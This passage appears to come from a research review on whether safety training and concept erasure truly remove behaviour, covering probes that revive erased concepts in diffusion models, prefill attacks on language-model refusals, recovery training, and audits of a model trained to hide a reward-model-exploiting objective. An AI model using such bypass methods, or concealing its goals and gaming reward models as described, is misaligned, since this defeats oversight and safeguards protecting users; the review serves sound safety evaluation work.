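Ideal erasure with η = 1 divides by the fit instead of multiplying by it. Dog images have a weight of 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11 and other images have a weight of 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so dogs make up about 0.12% of the images.

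| What the sampler does | Share of dogs |
|---|---|
| Original model, no prompt | 10% |
| Original model, prompt "dog" | 91% |
| Erased model, prompt "dog", η = 0.5 | 1.2% |
| Erased model, prompt "dog", η = 1 | 0.12% |
| Erased model, prompt "dog", η = 3 | 0.000015% |
| Erased model, no prompt, any η | 10% |

The last row is the ideal case, in which training changes only the prediction for "dog". No choice of η affects it.

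Ordinary guidance strengthens the suppression further. Putting the erased prediction into the classifier-free formula with λ = 7.5 multiplies η by 7.5, so dogs would appear in about one in four quadrillion prompted images. Real ESD models suppress some concepts far less than this, as the church example shows, so training must sometimes stop far short of its target.

A different change to the model could produce the same prompted rate. Suppose the prompt still multiplies the odds of a dog by 90, as in the original model, but the prior has changed so that dogs make up only about one in 73,000 unprompted images. The prompt "dog" then also yields 0.12% dogs, so no amount of sampling with that prompt would distinguish the two models.

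A tester could distinguish the two models by using an external classifier to steer unprompted sampling toward dogs. If the classifier multiplies the odds of a dog by 90, as the original prompt does, dogs rise from 10% to 91% in the first model but only to 0.12% in the second. The second model would also reach 91% if the tester made the steering three times as strong, because its prior for dogs is small rather than zero. The steering strength needed to produce dogs is therefore more informative than whether a dog ever appears.

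### Avoidance and destruction

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, make the same distinction for real erasure methods. In guidance-based avoidance, the model steers away from the concept when prompted but can still generate it. In destruction-based removal, the concept's unconditional likelihood falls while guidance keeps working. They applied seven methods to 13 concepts (ten kinds of object and the styles of Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol) and generated more than 100,000 images.

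Two of the methods were ESD-x and ESD-u. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates new cross-attention weights with a formula instead of training them gradually, and RECE repeats that kind of edit for inputs that still evoke the concept. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at denoising images of the concept. The Task Vector method trains a copy of the model to draw the concept and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that revive the concept and trains the model against them.

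The probes differ in how much help they give the model:

- Textual inversion searches for an embedding, the vector that stands for a word inside the model, that makes the model reproduce pictures of the concept. A related attack, UnlearnDiffAtk, searches for adversarial prompts.
- The inpainting probe hides the middle of a picture of the concept and has the erased model fill the gap.
- The completion probe lets the original model carry out the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps, and the erased model does the rest.
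- The noise probe uses the ordinary prompt but adds more random noise than usual at each step.
- The classifier probe trains a small network to recognize the concept in noisy latents and uses its gradient to steer the sampler.

The team also increased the strength of each erasure gradually and watched what the model drew in place of the concept.

Paper Notes' online summary of the conference paper *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column is the recognition rate for concepts the method was supposed to leave alone.

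| Method | Textual inversion | Inpainting | Completion after 5 steps | Extra noise | Classifier and noise together | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 69.1% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 75.6% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 69.1% | 37.8% | 30.7% | 73.3% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 68.2% | 36.5% | 13.0% | 36.7% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 6.2% | 66.8% | 2.4% | 11.0% | 35.1% | 60.4% |
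| STEREO | 6.3% | 63.8% | 3.2% | 1.1% | 20.3% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 61.7% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 4.1% | 52.2% |

ESD-u falls between the extremes, with 31.8% under textual inversion and 70.4% on unrelated concepts. Its lower figure under textual inversion fits the idea that training layers outside the prompt pathway affects the concept itself more, but 31.8% is still far from removal.

UCE and ESD-x look like avoidance on nearly every probe. After either method, a standard prompt with a deterministic sampler almost never produces the erased concept, but a single learned embedding brings it back in about two thirds of images or more. Gradient ascent looks most like destruction, but it also damages the rest of the model, which then draws unrelated concepts recognizably only 52% of the time. Among the methods in the table, those that best resist textual inversion tend to damage the rest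 of the model most.

A method can resist one kind of attack and fail against another. Against STEREO, which trains against adversarial prompts, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 3.7% of the time and textual inversion 6.3%, but a probe combining classifier steering with added noise succeeded 20.3% of the time. Against the Task Vector method, textual inversion succeeded 6.2% of the time and the combined probe 35.1%. The noise and classifier probes try several settings, so their success rates reflect what a persistent user could get, not what ordinary sampling produces.

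The noise probe also shows how much an erasure score depends on the sampler. With a deterministic sampler, which uses randomness only for the starting noise, the erased models drew the concept close to 0% of the time. With a standard sampler that adds fresh noise at each step, ESD-x produced recognizable images of the concept 20.4% of the time, and exaggerating the noise raised this to 30.7%. Most of the increase for ESD-x therefore came from switching from one common sampler to another, with the same weights and prompt. For ESD-u, the rates were 13.0% with the standard sampler and 27.7% with exaggerated noise.

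The images that replaced the erased concept also fit the distinction. As Lu and colleagues increased the strength of ESD, the concept abruptly gave way to varied images that resembled the model's unprompted output. Gradient ascent and the Task Vector method instead degraded the concept gradually, shifting it toward something similar. The density p(x) / p(c | x)^η predicts the pattern seen with ESD. In the dog example, after erasure at η = 1, the prompt "dog" gives almost exactly the unprompted distribution without dogs.

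Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods work by avoidance. The evidence for this is good for UCE and ESD-x, which fail many different probes. The evidence that any method destroys a concept is weaker. They define destruction by the concept's unconditional likelihood, but the probes don't measure how often the concept appears in images generated without a prompt. For something as uncommon as a cassette player, measuring this could require a very large number of samples. Resistance to the probes is indirect evidence that the prior has changed, and a model that steers away from the concept more forcefully might resist them too. The experiments also cover only Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old model.

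### Does a half-made image supply the concept?

A critic could object that some of these probes give the model the concept it is supposed to have lost. Completing a mostly drawn church may require little knowledge of churches.

The objection seems right for inpainting. The scores range only from 61.7% to 69.1%, and gradient ascent, which yields almost nothing under the other probes, scores barely below ESD-x. The classifier can probably identify the object from the visible border of the picture, whatever the erased model paints in the middle. Interpreting the scores would require knowing the classifier's accuracy when the middle is filled with a plain patch, or by a model never trained on the concept.

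Completion, the image counterpart of prefilling a language model's reply, is harder to dismiss. After 5 of 50 steps the latent is still mostly noise, although the broad layout may already be settled. All the erased models start from the same kind of partly denoised image, but the model erased with UCE completes it as the erased concept 42.7% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the model erased with gradient ascent. The starting image alone can't explain a gap that large, so it must come from a difference in the models' weights.

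General damage to the model doesn't explain the gap either. Gradient ascent scores about 30% lower than UCE on unrelated concepts, but nearly 40 times lower on completion. However, gradient ascent trains the model to denoise pictures of the concept badly, so the model may have learned to spoil such pictures rather than forgotten how to complete them. A low completion rate could therefore mean either. A high rate is better evidence that the knowledge survived, though a model with no concept of a French horn might still fill a horn-shaped layout with plausible brass tubing. Running the probe on a model trained without the concept would show how often that happens.

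Searches for a special input raise the same problem, and it gets worse as the input gets larger. Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2025), in *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, worked backward from images to find starting noise from which erased models generate high-quality pictures of the erased concept. They conclude that the information persists in the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, however, the starting noise for a standard image has 16,384 numbers, as many as the finished latent, so noise calculated from a picture can carry much of that picture. A learned word embedding has only 768 numbers and must work for many different samples of starting noise, so it has much less room to encode an image.

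*M-ErasureBench* (2026) combines an empty prompt with starting noise calculated from a picture. The erased concept reappeared more than half the time in most categories, even when the tester had no access to the erased model's weights. The result shows that the erased models can still turn such noise into a picture of the concept. It does not show how often they would produce the concept in unconditional sampling, which requires random starting noise as well as an empty prompt.

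The noise probe avoids the objection because it supplies only the concept's ordinary name and more randomness, with no picture or searched-for input. ESD-x still generates the concept in 30.7% of images under this probe, so the shapes and textures have to come from its weights. This probe gives the clearest evidence that the concept survives erasure, although for most methods it recovers less than textual inversion does.

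### Negative prompts on an erased model

If erasure works by redirecting a prompt, it should also interfere with negative guidance, which relies on the same prompt to locate the concept. The ideal ESD model makes this plain. For the erased concept, the difference between its prompted and empty-prompt predictions is

ε(x, c) − ε(x) = −η [ε∗(x, c) − ε∗(x)]

After erasure, the concept's name steers the sampler away from the concept. Using that name as a negative prompt subtracts this change in direction, so the two minus signs cancel and the sampler moves toward the concept. In the dog example with η = 1, using "dog" as a negative prompt of strength 1 would raise the share of dogs from 10% to 91%.

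Real models don't follow the ideal so closely, but Shin, Na and colleagues found that the two defenses do combine badly (*Prompt-Based Safety Guidance Is Ineffective for Unlearned Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, 2025). They used DUO, an erasure method that learns from pairs of unsafe and safe images, so the calculation for ESD doesn't apply to it directly. They trained four versions with different values of a parameter β, where a lower β lets the model move further from the original. They added Safe Latent Diffusion to each version, first with ordinary negative prompts, such as "Nudity" or "bleeding", and then with an embedding learned by textual inversion on the erased model. The table shows the percentage of unsafe prompts that led to a safe image.

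| β | Nudity: DUO alone | With negative words | With learned embedding | Violence: DUO alone | With negative words | With learned embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 89.7% | 94.7% | 100% | 60.7% | 56.0% | 62.0% |
| 500 | 92.6% | 93.7% | 97.9% | 75.3% | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 | 71.6% | 71.6% | 99.0% | 61.3% | 76.0% | 88.0% |
| 2,000 | 44.2% | 48.4% | 93.7% | 18.7% | 58.0% | 76.0% |

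For nudity, negative words added at most five points, and when combined with SAFREE, another guidance method, they made results worse on two of the four versions. For violence, however, they tripled the success rate on the most lightly edited version, and their benefit disappeared only as the editing got stronger. This makes sense if the words still pointed to violent imagery in the lightly edited model and gradually stopped doing so. The paper's title is too sweeping for violence. Differences of a few points also mean little, because the tests used 95 nudity prompts and 150 violence prompts.

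The learned embedding improved the defense in every version. Shin and colleagues found it using 77 nude images or 150 violent ones and about 15 minutes of computing on a single graphics card. Negative guidance works with this embedding only if the erased model's prediction for it resembles the unwanted content, so the model must still be able to represent that content. An embedding learned on one version also worked on the other three, and it produced a harmful image when the team gave it to the original Stable Diffusion as a prompt. The search is therefore less likely to have merely exploited a quirk of one edited model. The stronger defense also made the resulting images resemble the original model's output less closely.

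### When the weights change again

The probes described so far do not change the edited model's weights. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) criticizes earlier work for focusing almost entirely on prompts, and tests whether small changes to the weights can reverse an erasure. The erased concepts often reappeared after light fine-tuning of models edited with UCE and ESD.

How much this proves depends on the images used for retraining. Gandikota and colleagues, describing earlier work, note that diffusion models can learn a new subject from a handful of pictures. So if the retraining images show the erased concept, its return is evidence that it survived only if it takes less training, or fewer images, than a model without the concept would need. Fine-tuning on unrelated pictures is a stricter test. If churches were the erased concept and they reappear after training on photographs of fruit, the model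 could not have learned them from those photographs.

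## What happens when the start of the reply is already written

A tester can check a language model for a suppressed behavior without changing the weights or the user's request. The tester writes the first k tokens of the reply, lets the model continue, and counts how often the continuation shows the behavior. With k = 0, this measures the default rate. Longer openings show how far into a reply the suppression reaches. Auditors also prefill replies to draw out information that a model has learned to conceal, but most measurements of this depth test only whether models trained to refuse harmful requests will answer them.

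The tester must be able to write the start of the assistant's turn, which anyone running an open-weight model can do. In *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) found that all major current open-weight models remain vulnerable, although some reasoning models resist generic openings. Anthropic once offered prefilling as an official feature for its Claude models and, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, recommended it for skipping preambles and enforcing formats such as JSON. Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefilling, according to the February entry in Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which gives no reason. Outsiders therefore can't run the test on that model through Anthropic's interface. Removing prefilling from the interface doesn't change the model's weights, so how the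 model would continue a harmful opening remains an open question.

### How deep the difference goes

If training had only made harmful openings rare, as in the idealized derivation with equal rewards, an aligned model and its base model would agree once a harmful opening was in place. Qi and colleagues checked this in two ways. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and obtained a harmful answer to each from a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had lost its safety training. They then fed these answers to both models and compared the models' predictions at every position:

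D(k) = KL(π_aligned(· | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁) ‖ π_base(· | x, h₁ … hₖ₋₁))

Here x is the request and h₁ … hₖ₋₁ are the tokens of the harmful answer before position k. For both Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

For the other measurement, the team had the aligned Llama model continue from the first k tokens, and GPT-4 judged whether the output was harmful. Without an opening, the model gave no harmful answers to these requests. The table shows the rate of harmful answers after openings of different lengths, for the original model and for a version with extra training on recoveries.

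| Harmful tokens supplied | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The first five tokens account for most of the increase in harmful outputs, and the next 35 add only 15 percentage points. The suppression in this model therefore depends heavily on how the reply begins, but not entirely, since 43% of the outputs were still not harmful when the first 40 tokens were already written.

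The supplied text could inflate the rates if a judge counted it as harmful, but this can't explain much of the result. The recovery-trained model (last column) received the same openings, and GPT-4 judged only 4.5% of its outputs harmful at the greatest depth.

How often the suppressed behavior appears after a prewritten opening is more direct evidence about suppression than the model's divergence from its base model, which also reflects changes unrelated to safety. *ShallowDefend* compares a safety-trained model and an unaligned version with their common base model. Both diverge sharply from the base model at the first token and stay different from it throughout the reply, because both delay committing to an answer while the base model starts answering immediately. A tester who measured only this divergence would find deep changes in the unaligned version too.

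### Training on recoveries

Ordinary safety training gives a model little practice at abandoning a harmful reply. Reinforcement learning provides few samples of this, and people who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. Qi and colleagues therefore constructed examples from 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. They joined the start of each harmful answer directly to the refusal, so the harmful answer appears to break off mid-sentence.

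During training, the harmful opening was absent half the time and otherwise had a random length between 1 and 100 tokens. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model learned to recover from the harmful text without learning to write it. The team also included ordinary requests with the original model's answers, to keep the trained model's other behavior stable.

The training reduced harmful outputs and increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, so the model shows both signs of deeper suppression required by Young's analysis. Its general ability fell slightly. In a standard comparison of answers to everyday instructions, its win rate against an older OpenAI model dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

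The benefit of recovery training partly extended to tests without a supplied opening. Prompts optimized by computer to defeat the refusal succeeded 65.6% of the time on the AdvBench benchmark before the training and 19.0% afterwards. On HEx-PHI, the success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. So a model can become much better at recovering from bad openings and still give harmful answers to nearly a fifth of these optimized prompts.

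Qi and colleagues supplied at most 40 tokens in these tests. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested refusal much further into a reply in *Any-Depth Alignment*. They fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests, collected answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens, and used the beginnings of these answers as openings. Each tested model then continued the reply, and they searched its next 50 tokens for phrases typical of a refusal. On AdvBench, the refusal rate of ordinary aligned models fell from nearly 100% to below 10% with a 25-token opening. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly, but it was below 25% with a 100-token opening.

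Recovery training also helped at this depth. After 500 harmful tokens from AdvBench answers, the standard version of Google's Gemma-2-9B refused 0.4% of the time, and a recovery-trained version refused 58.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues say the method merely moves the point of failure deeper. That seems too harsh for this model, which still refused more than half the time after 500 tokens, even though the method's training examples place the refusal within roughly the first hundred.

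Their objection is stronger on durability. They fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. Fifty training steps reduced its refusal rate following a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, report that their recovery-trained Llama lost less of its safety than the original model when they fine-tuned it on harmless data. Both results can be true if refusals at the start of a reply survive such training better than recoveries in the middle. Training on ordinary instruction data teaches the model to continue smoothly, which conflicts directly with breaking off halfway.

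A model that can recover from a prewritten opening may still be vulnerable to other inputs. One automatic method of rewriting prompts succeeded 92% of the time against the ordinary Gemma and 94% of the time against the recovery-trained version. Qi and colleagues, by contrast, found that Llama improved against optimized prompts, so a result for one model and one kind of prompt is a poor guide to another.

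Other training methods can also deepen suppression, but again unevenly across models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a defense developed mainly against adversarial prompts. Across five models and prewritten openings of 5 to 25 tokens, the defense reduced the average rate of harmful answers from 49.6% to 21.7%, but Llama3-8B still gave harmful answers at least 83.5% of the time.

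Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a bad opening can also occur in the reasoning. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half of the training examples with misleading reasoning. This reasoning favors complying with harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the model has to learn to answer correctly despite it. A model trained only on the openings that favor compliance could score well by refusing whenever a reply starts strangely, but that shortcut fails when the opening is overcautious and the request is harmless.

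### Unlikely tokens that still rank high

Recovery training makes a harmful continuation improbable but may not move it far down the model's list of candidates. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a model gives one harmful token a probability of 60%, another 30%, and the first word of a refusal 0.1%. Training then raises the refusal word's score until its probability is 98%. If no other score changes, the other tokens share the remaining 2% in the same proportions as before. The two harmful tokens drop to about 1.2% and 0.6%, but they move only from first and second on the list to second and third.

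Real training changes many scores at once, so this outcome isn't inevitable. However, *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment*, presented at ICML 2026, found that after recovery training, harmful continuations still rank among the likelier next tokens. Measuring the rate of harmful replies under ordinary sampling can miss this, because such sampling rarely picks a token with a probability of 1%.

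Ordinary recovery training makes the refusal in each training example more likely but does little to directly control how the tokens below it are ranked. The paper's remedy is to train the model to match the target distribution's ranking of tokens as well as its probabilities. In the example, a model that had learned this ranking would place other ways of refusing just below the most likely refusal word, and harmful tokens far down the list.

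The method, called PRESTO, adds a training penalty to attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier tokens to predict the next one. The penalty limits how much the model attends to the harmful opening, so its predictions have to rely more on the user's request. Tokens that ranked highly mainly because they fit the opening should then rank lower. In tests that searched for the remaining harmful continuations, PRESTO improved the average score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark for harmful answers, by up to 4.7 times across three open models.

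This suppresses the behavior more strongly, but it does so by reducing the trigger's influence. A model that has learned to ignore a harmful opening may still be able to write the rest of the answer, so better ranks are not evidence that the ability is gone.

### Refusal can return as well

A harmful opening suppresses refusal but may not remove it. Zhang and colleagues found that refusal often comes back, with no change to the weights, if a program reinserts the assistant header partway through the reply. The header is the part of the chat template that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The program does this on a side branch, lets the model write up to 20 tokens there, and stops the main reply if those tokens contain a refusal.

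The team also asked the model whether its previous response was harmful, and trained a probe (a small classifier) on the model's activations at the inserted header. The table shows the percentage of harmful replies that each method caught or refused on Gemma-2-9B after a 500-token opening, for requests from four benchmarks.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
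| No defense | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header inserted again | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Model asked to judge its reply | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Probe at the inserted header | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, inserting the header restored refusal to more than 95%, even after harmful openings of 500 tokens (third row). The results in the first row therefore don't mean that those tokens wiped out the model's safety training. The safe behavior survives but depends on context, much as the harmful behavior survives refusal training.

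Zhang and colleagues interpret the result as the model reconsidering what it has written. The chat template suggests a simpler explanation. For Gemma, the inserted text includes the marker that ends a turn, so the harmful passage becomes a finished reply and the model starts a new one. Safety training changed the model most at the start of a reply. The method also worked less well on a DeepSeek reasoning model with weaker safety training, as one would expect if the header that opens the new reply triggers a trained refusal.

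The probe gives some evidence that the model also registers the harm. It distinguished harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy at the header, and was consistently less accurate at the last token of the reply. In one example, Gemma's refusal-related features stayed almost inactive throughout the harmful text and became active at the inserted header. But the harmful training texts came from the fine-tuned GPT model, and the harmless ones from two public collections of conversations. The probe may partly have learned to recognize the GPT model's style, which also appears in the openings used for testing. Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information about harm, since the model can keep producing harmful text while the probe flags it.

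### What a harmful continuation is evidence of

The opening of a reply is evidence about what kind of text the model is completing. In the mixture argument, a prefilled opening can raise the bad component's weight just as a prompt can. A model that predicts text accurately should continue a half-written set of instructions with more instructions, so doing this doesn't necessarily show that the model tends to produce such text without the opening.

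Qi and colleagues tested the reverse case by giving base models the same harmful requests and beginning the replies with a refusal.

| Base model | No opening | Reply begins "I cannot" | Reply begins "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 68.6% harmful | 16.4% harmful | 2.1% harmful |
| Gemma 7B | 85.4% harmful | 8.7% harmful | 1.0% harmful |

When the reply already begins with a few words of refusal, these base models look almost as safe as their aligned versions. Few people would conclude that the base models had a hidden disposition to refuse, since text that begins as a refusal normally continues as one. By the same reasoning, when an aligned model continues a harmful opening, that doesn't show that it has a hidden disposition to do harm. Lyu and colleagues measured a rise in token probability after the opening of a refusal, and this rise also occurred in harmful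 answers.

The continuation gives some evidence of what the model can do, especially when the opening is short. Five tokens contain almost none of a long answer's content, so if the rest is accurate and specific, it must come from the weights or the request. An opening of 500 tokens may already contain much of the answer, which makes the continuation weaker evidence that knowledge survived but a harder test of whether the model can recover.

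Neither kind of test measures how often the behavior would occur by itself. If a model wrote a given opening once in a million replies and followed it with a harmful answer 57% of the time, that opening would account for about 0.6 harmful answers per million replies. The prefilled test measures only the 57%, because the tester supplies the opening.

Measuring what safety training changed requires comparing the aligned and base models after the same opening. Llama's aligned version gave harmful answers 57.0% of the time after a 40-token opening, not far below the base model's 68.6% with no opening. The base model's rate would probably be higher with the same 40 tokens. If the two models then gave harmful answers equally often, safety training would have had no measurable effect on behavior after that opening. A lower rate in the aligned model would mean that some of the suppression remains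 after 40 tokens.

A model that had never learned the behavior would show how much the opening contributes. Call the three models' harmful rates after the same opening A for the aligned model, B for the base model and N for the model that never learned it. The share of the learned difference that survives alignment is then

(A − N) / (B − N)

With the aligned model's rate A at 57% and a hypothetical B of 80%, about two thirds of the difference survives if N is 10%. If N is 50%, because almost any fluent model can extend the opening into something the judge calls harmful, less than a quarter survives.

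This third model is readily available only when researchers added the behavior themselves. For example, He and colleagues trained a model to follow planted hints. A tester could begin each answer with a sentence that relies on the hint, then compare how often the original and repaired models go on to choose the wrong option.

Zhang and colleagues' keyword measure suits their purpose of finding out whether refusals return, but it can't distinguish surviving harmful ability from a missing habit of refusing. A model that had never learned to refuse would almost never write a refusal phrase, so it would look completely unsafe even if its continuations were useless. The measure also misses refusals that come after the 50-token window and replies that steer toward harmless advice without using a standard refusal phrase.

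To test whether the harmful content of an opening matters, a tester could compare harmful openings with neutral ones of the same length that only restate the request or describe its background. If harmful answers returned just as often after neutral openings, the refusal would depend on coming first in the reply, and any text that displaced it would be enough to prevent it. If they returned only after harmful openings, the content would be at least part of the cause. A tester could also begin replies to harmless requests with overcautious openings. A model that follows these as readily as harmful openings probably follows openings in general, with no special readiness to do harm.

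The objection about supplied text is weaker when the model writes the opening itself. Qi and colleagues also varied the settings that control how randomly Llama-2-7B-Chat picks its tokens, without writing any of the reply. Harmful requests from HEx-PHI succeeded 54.9% of the time, and recovery training reduced the rate to 11.3%. Every opening came from the model's own probabilities, although the settings can make unlikely tokens more common than in normal use. The results are better evidence than a prefilled reply that the harmful answers remained within the model's own distribution, but they don't show how often those answers would appear under ordinary sampling.

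## Sampling without a prompt or outside the assistant's turn

A tester who writes the opening of a reply supplies part of the behavior being tested. Testers can instead let the model write more of the text, including the parts a user would normally write. Safety training mostly uses rewards or example replies to shape what the model writes in the assistant's turn, so text outside that turn is a natural place to look for behavior that the training didn't change.

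### Four ways to sample

| Method | What the tester supplies | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | At most the start-of-text token | A document of any kind |
| No template | Ordinary text without the chat markers | A continuation of that text |
| Template only | The markers that open a user's turn | A user's message, and usually a reply too |
| User's turn | A conversation and the markers for the next user's turn | The user's next message |

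Only sampling with an empty prompt draws from the unconditional distribution in the strict sense. Even then, lowering the temperature changes the distribution by making likely tokens more likely and rare ones rarer. At a temperature of 0.5, a token with a 1% probability drops to about 0.01% if the only alternative has a 99% probability. Most empty-prompt samples are also unrelated to the behavior in question.

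Text without a template is still a prompt, and the model's continuation depends on that text. Sampling from the template alone covers only the part of the model's unconditional distribution that starts with the template, and doesn't measure how large that part is. Suppose that, without a prompt, a model opens a chat in 5% of its documents and misbehaves in 2% of those chats. Template-only sampling measures the 2%, but these chats add only 0.1 percentage points to the unconditional rate of misbehavior. When the model is sampled in the user's turn, its output depends on the user role and on the conversation so far.

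Anyone with an open-weight model can use all four methods. Companies that host closed models usually add the template themselves, so outsiders can't use most of these methods on them.

### Post-training changes the prior too

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on chat can also change what the model writes without a prompt, and the evidence suggests that it does.

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, studied OLMo 2 13B, an open model with published post-training data. They gave the model only the markers that open a user's turn, let it write, and searched the published data for the closest match to each sample. They measured closeness with an embedding model, which turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. In one case OLMo wrote an arithmetic question from the training data with the same worked solution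 and slightly different multiple-choice options. A character-by-character comparison would have missed this match, and the team estimates that such comparisons undercount the extracted data at least tenfold.

Over 1,000 samples of each kind, similarity to the nearest training example averaged 0.892 with the user's marker and 0.857 with the start-of-text token alone. The markers bring the samples closer to the post-training data. But the gap is hard to interpret, because any two texts on the same subject can score well above zero, and the team counts a sample as memorized only at 0.95 or above. The comparison also omits the base model, so it doesn't show how far post-training moved the samples generated from the start-of-text token alone.

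A second experiment gives a better idea of how much the samples contain. The team trained a smaller OLMo base model on about 930,000 extracted samples. It did about as well on most benchmarks as one trained on the original data, but it scored 50% instead of 66% on following instructions.

The results for reinforcement learning are more surprising. Open-Reasoner-Zero was trained from a Qwen 2.5 base model with rewards for answering questions, not for writing them. Yet Barbero and colleagues found that it reproduced some training questions word for word when they gave it only the start of the template. For some questions, the probability it assigned to the text had risen from about 10⁻¹¹ in the base model to 10⁻⁵. The team does not know the mechanism, but such a side effect is possible because the model uses the same weights to predict questions and answers.

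A chat model's prior therefore differs from the base model's. Misbehavior in its unprompted text may come from pretraining or from later training examples, including those meant to teach the model to refuse. Sampling the base model in the same way would help distinguish these sources.

### A model trained to hide its objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden objective and then measured how often the model revealed it. They continued pretraining Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents, such as blog posts and paper abstracts, which claimed that the reward models used in RLHF make 52 specific errors, for example rating recipes more highly if they contain chocolate. The team then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that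 it had learned a general objective of doing whatever its training data indicated that reward models rate highly. The team also trained it not to reveal this objective, even under adversarial questioning.

The concealment training covered only the assistant's replies. To see whether the concealment carried over to other speakers, the team asked the model about its goals and then let it write both sides of the rest of the conversation. They also tried plain-text prompts about the assistant and an empty prompt.

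| Text examined | Samples | Share revealing the fictional errors |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's turns in self-written conversations | 900 | 0.2% |
| User's turns in the same conversations | 900 | 1.2% |
| Empty prompt | 500 | 2.4% |
| Plain-text prompts about the assistant | 500 | 11.4% |

The simulated user gave the secret away more often than the assistant did, but the rate of 1.2% rests on 11 conversations. An empty prompt, which doesn't mention AI, worked better. Some of what the simulated user wrote may therefore reflect a general tendency to produce text about the errors rather than a character willing to talk. The plain-text prompts worked best, but at least one of them already described the assistant as putting chocolate in recipes and asked for the root cause. An auditor would have to notice the odd recipes before writing that prompt.

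The paper warns that the training documents made all these methods unrealistically effective, because they contained the secret explicitly and were used late in training. Marks, in a comment under the team's forum post, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), called the 2.4% purely an artifact of the training and estimated that it would have been about 0% if the documents had been part of ordinary pretraining. He also described simulating the user as "only marginally effective".

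A rough calculation supports him. The team gave its auditors a sample of pretraining data in which one document in 10,000 was synthetic. A model that reproduced that mix would write about the errors at the same rate, so 500 empty-prompt samples would have only a 5% chance of including even one document about them.

Another reason not to read the 2.4% as a rate of misbehavior is that a model can probably write about the errors without exploiting them. After reading the documents, but before being trained to exploit the errors, the model exploited them about as rarely as the original Haiku did. It had no hidden objective at that stage, but presumably it would still have written about the errors when given an empty prompt. Such text is evidence of what the model has read, and an auditor needs other tests to find out whether the model acts on it.

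Someone also has to recognize the evidence in the samples. Four teams audited the model without knowing its hidden objective, and one of them tried the empty prompt. The model produced a few long texts that briefly mentioned the errors. The team overlooked these mentions but still found the objective by prefilling replies and searching the training data.

### Secrets and censored facts

The documents in that experiment stated the secret explicitly. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this in two of their three settings in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it, then gave samples to a smaller language model, which had to guess the secret.

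In the first setting, called Taboo, a version of Google's Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word such as "gold" without saying it. The word doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. In the second, another version of Gemma gives advice that fits a user of one gender while claiming not to know the user's gender. In the third, Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction written in Base64, a simple encoding of text, but refuses to decode it.

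For the user's-turn test, the team wrote an exchange in which the assistant declines to tell its secret and invites the user to guess. They then began the user's answer with words such as "Yes, it's:" and let the model finish it. This method and prefilling the assistant's reply each led to the right answer more than 90% of the time for the gender and the encoded instruction.

The user's turn was partly prefilled, so these figures reflect both a change of speaker and a leading opening. A random guess about gender is right half the time. For the encoded instruction, the guesser had five attempts, and the secret was in the prompt, in a code that the original Llama could already partly read. That setting tests whether the model will decode text in its prompt, and provides little evidence about its prior.

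On Taboo, by contrast, every method struggled. Cywiński and colleagues attribute this to fine-tuning that strongly suppresses the particular English word. Combining the same methods with a request for the word in another language noticeably improved the results. So the suppression carried over from the assistant's turn to the user's, but it applied more to the English word itself than to the knowledge behind it.

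All of these researchers planted the secrets themselves. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, instead used Chinese models whose developers had trained them to avoid or misstate politically sensitive facts. They chose 90 questions on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and collected more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain. The models sometimes answered correctly, so they evidently contained at least some of the facts.

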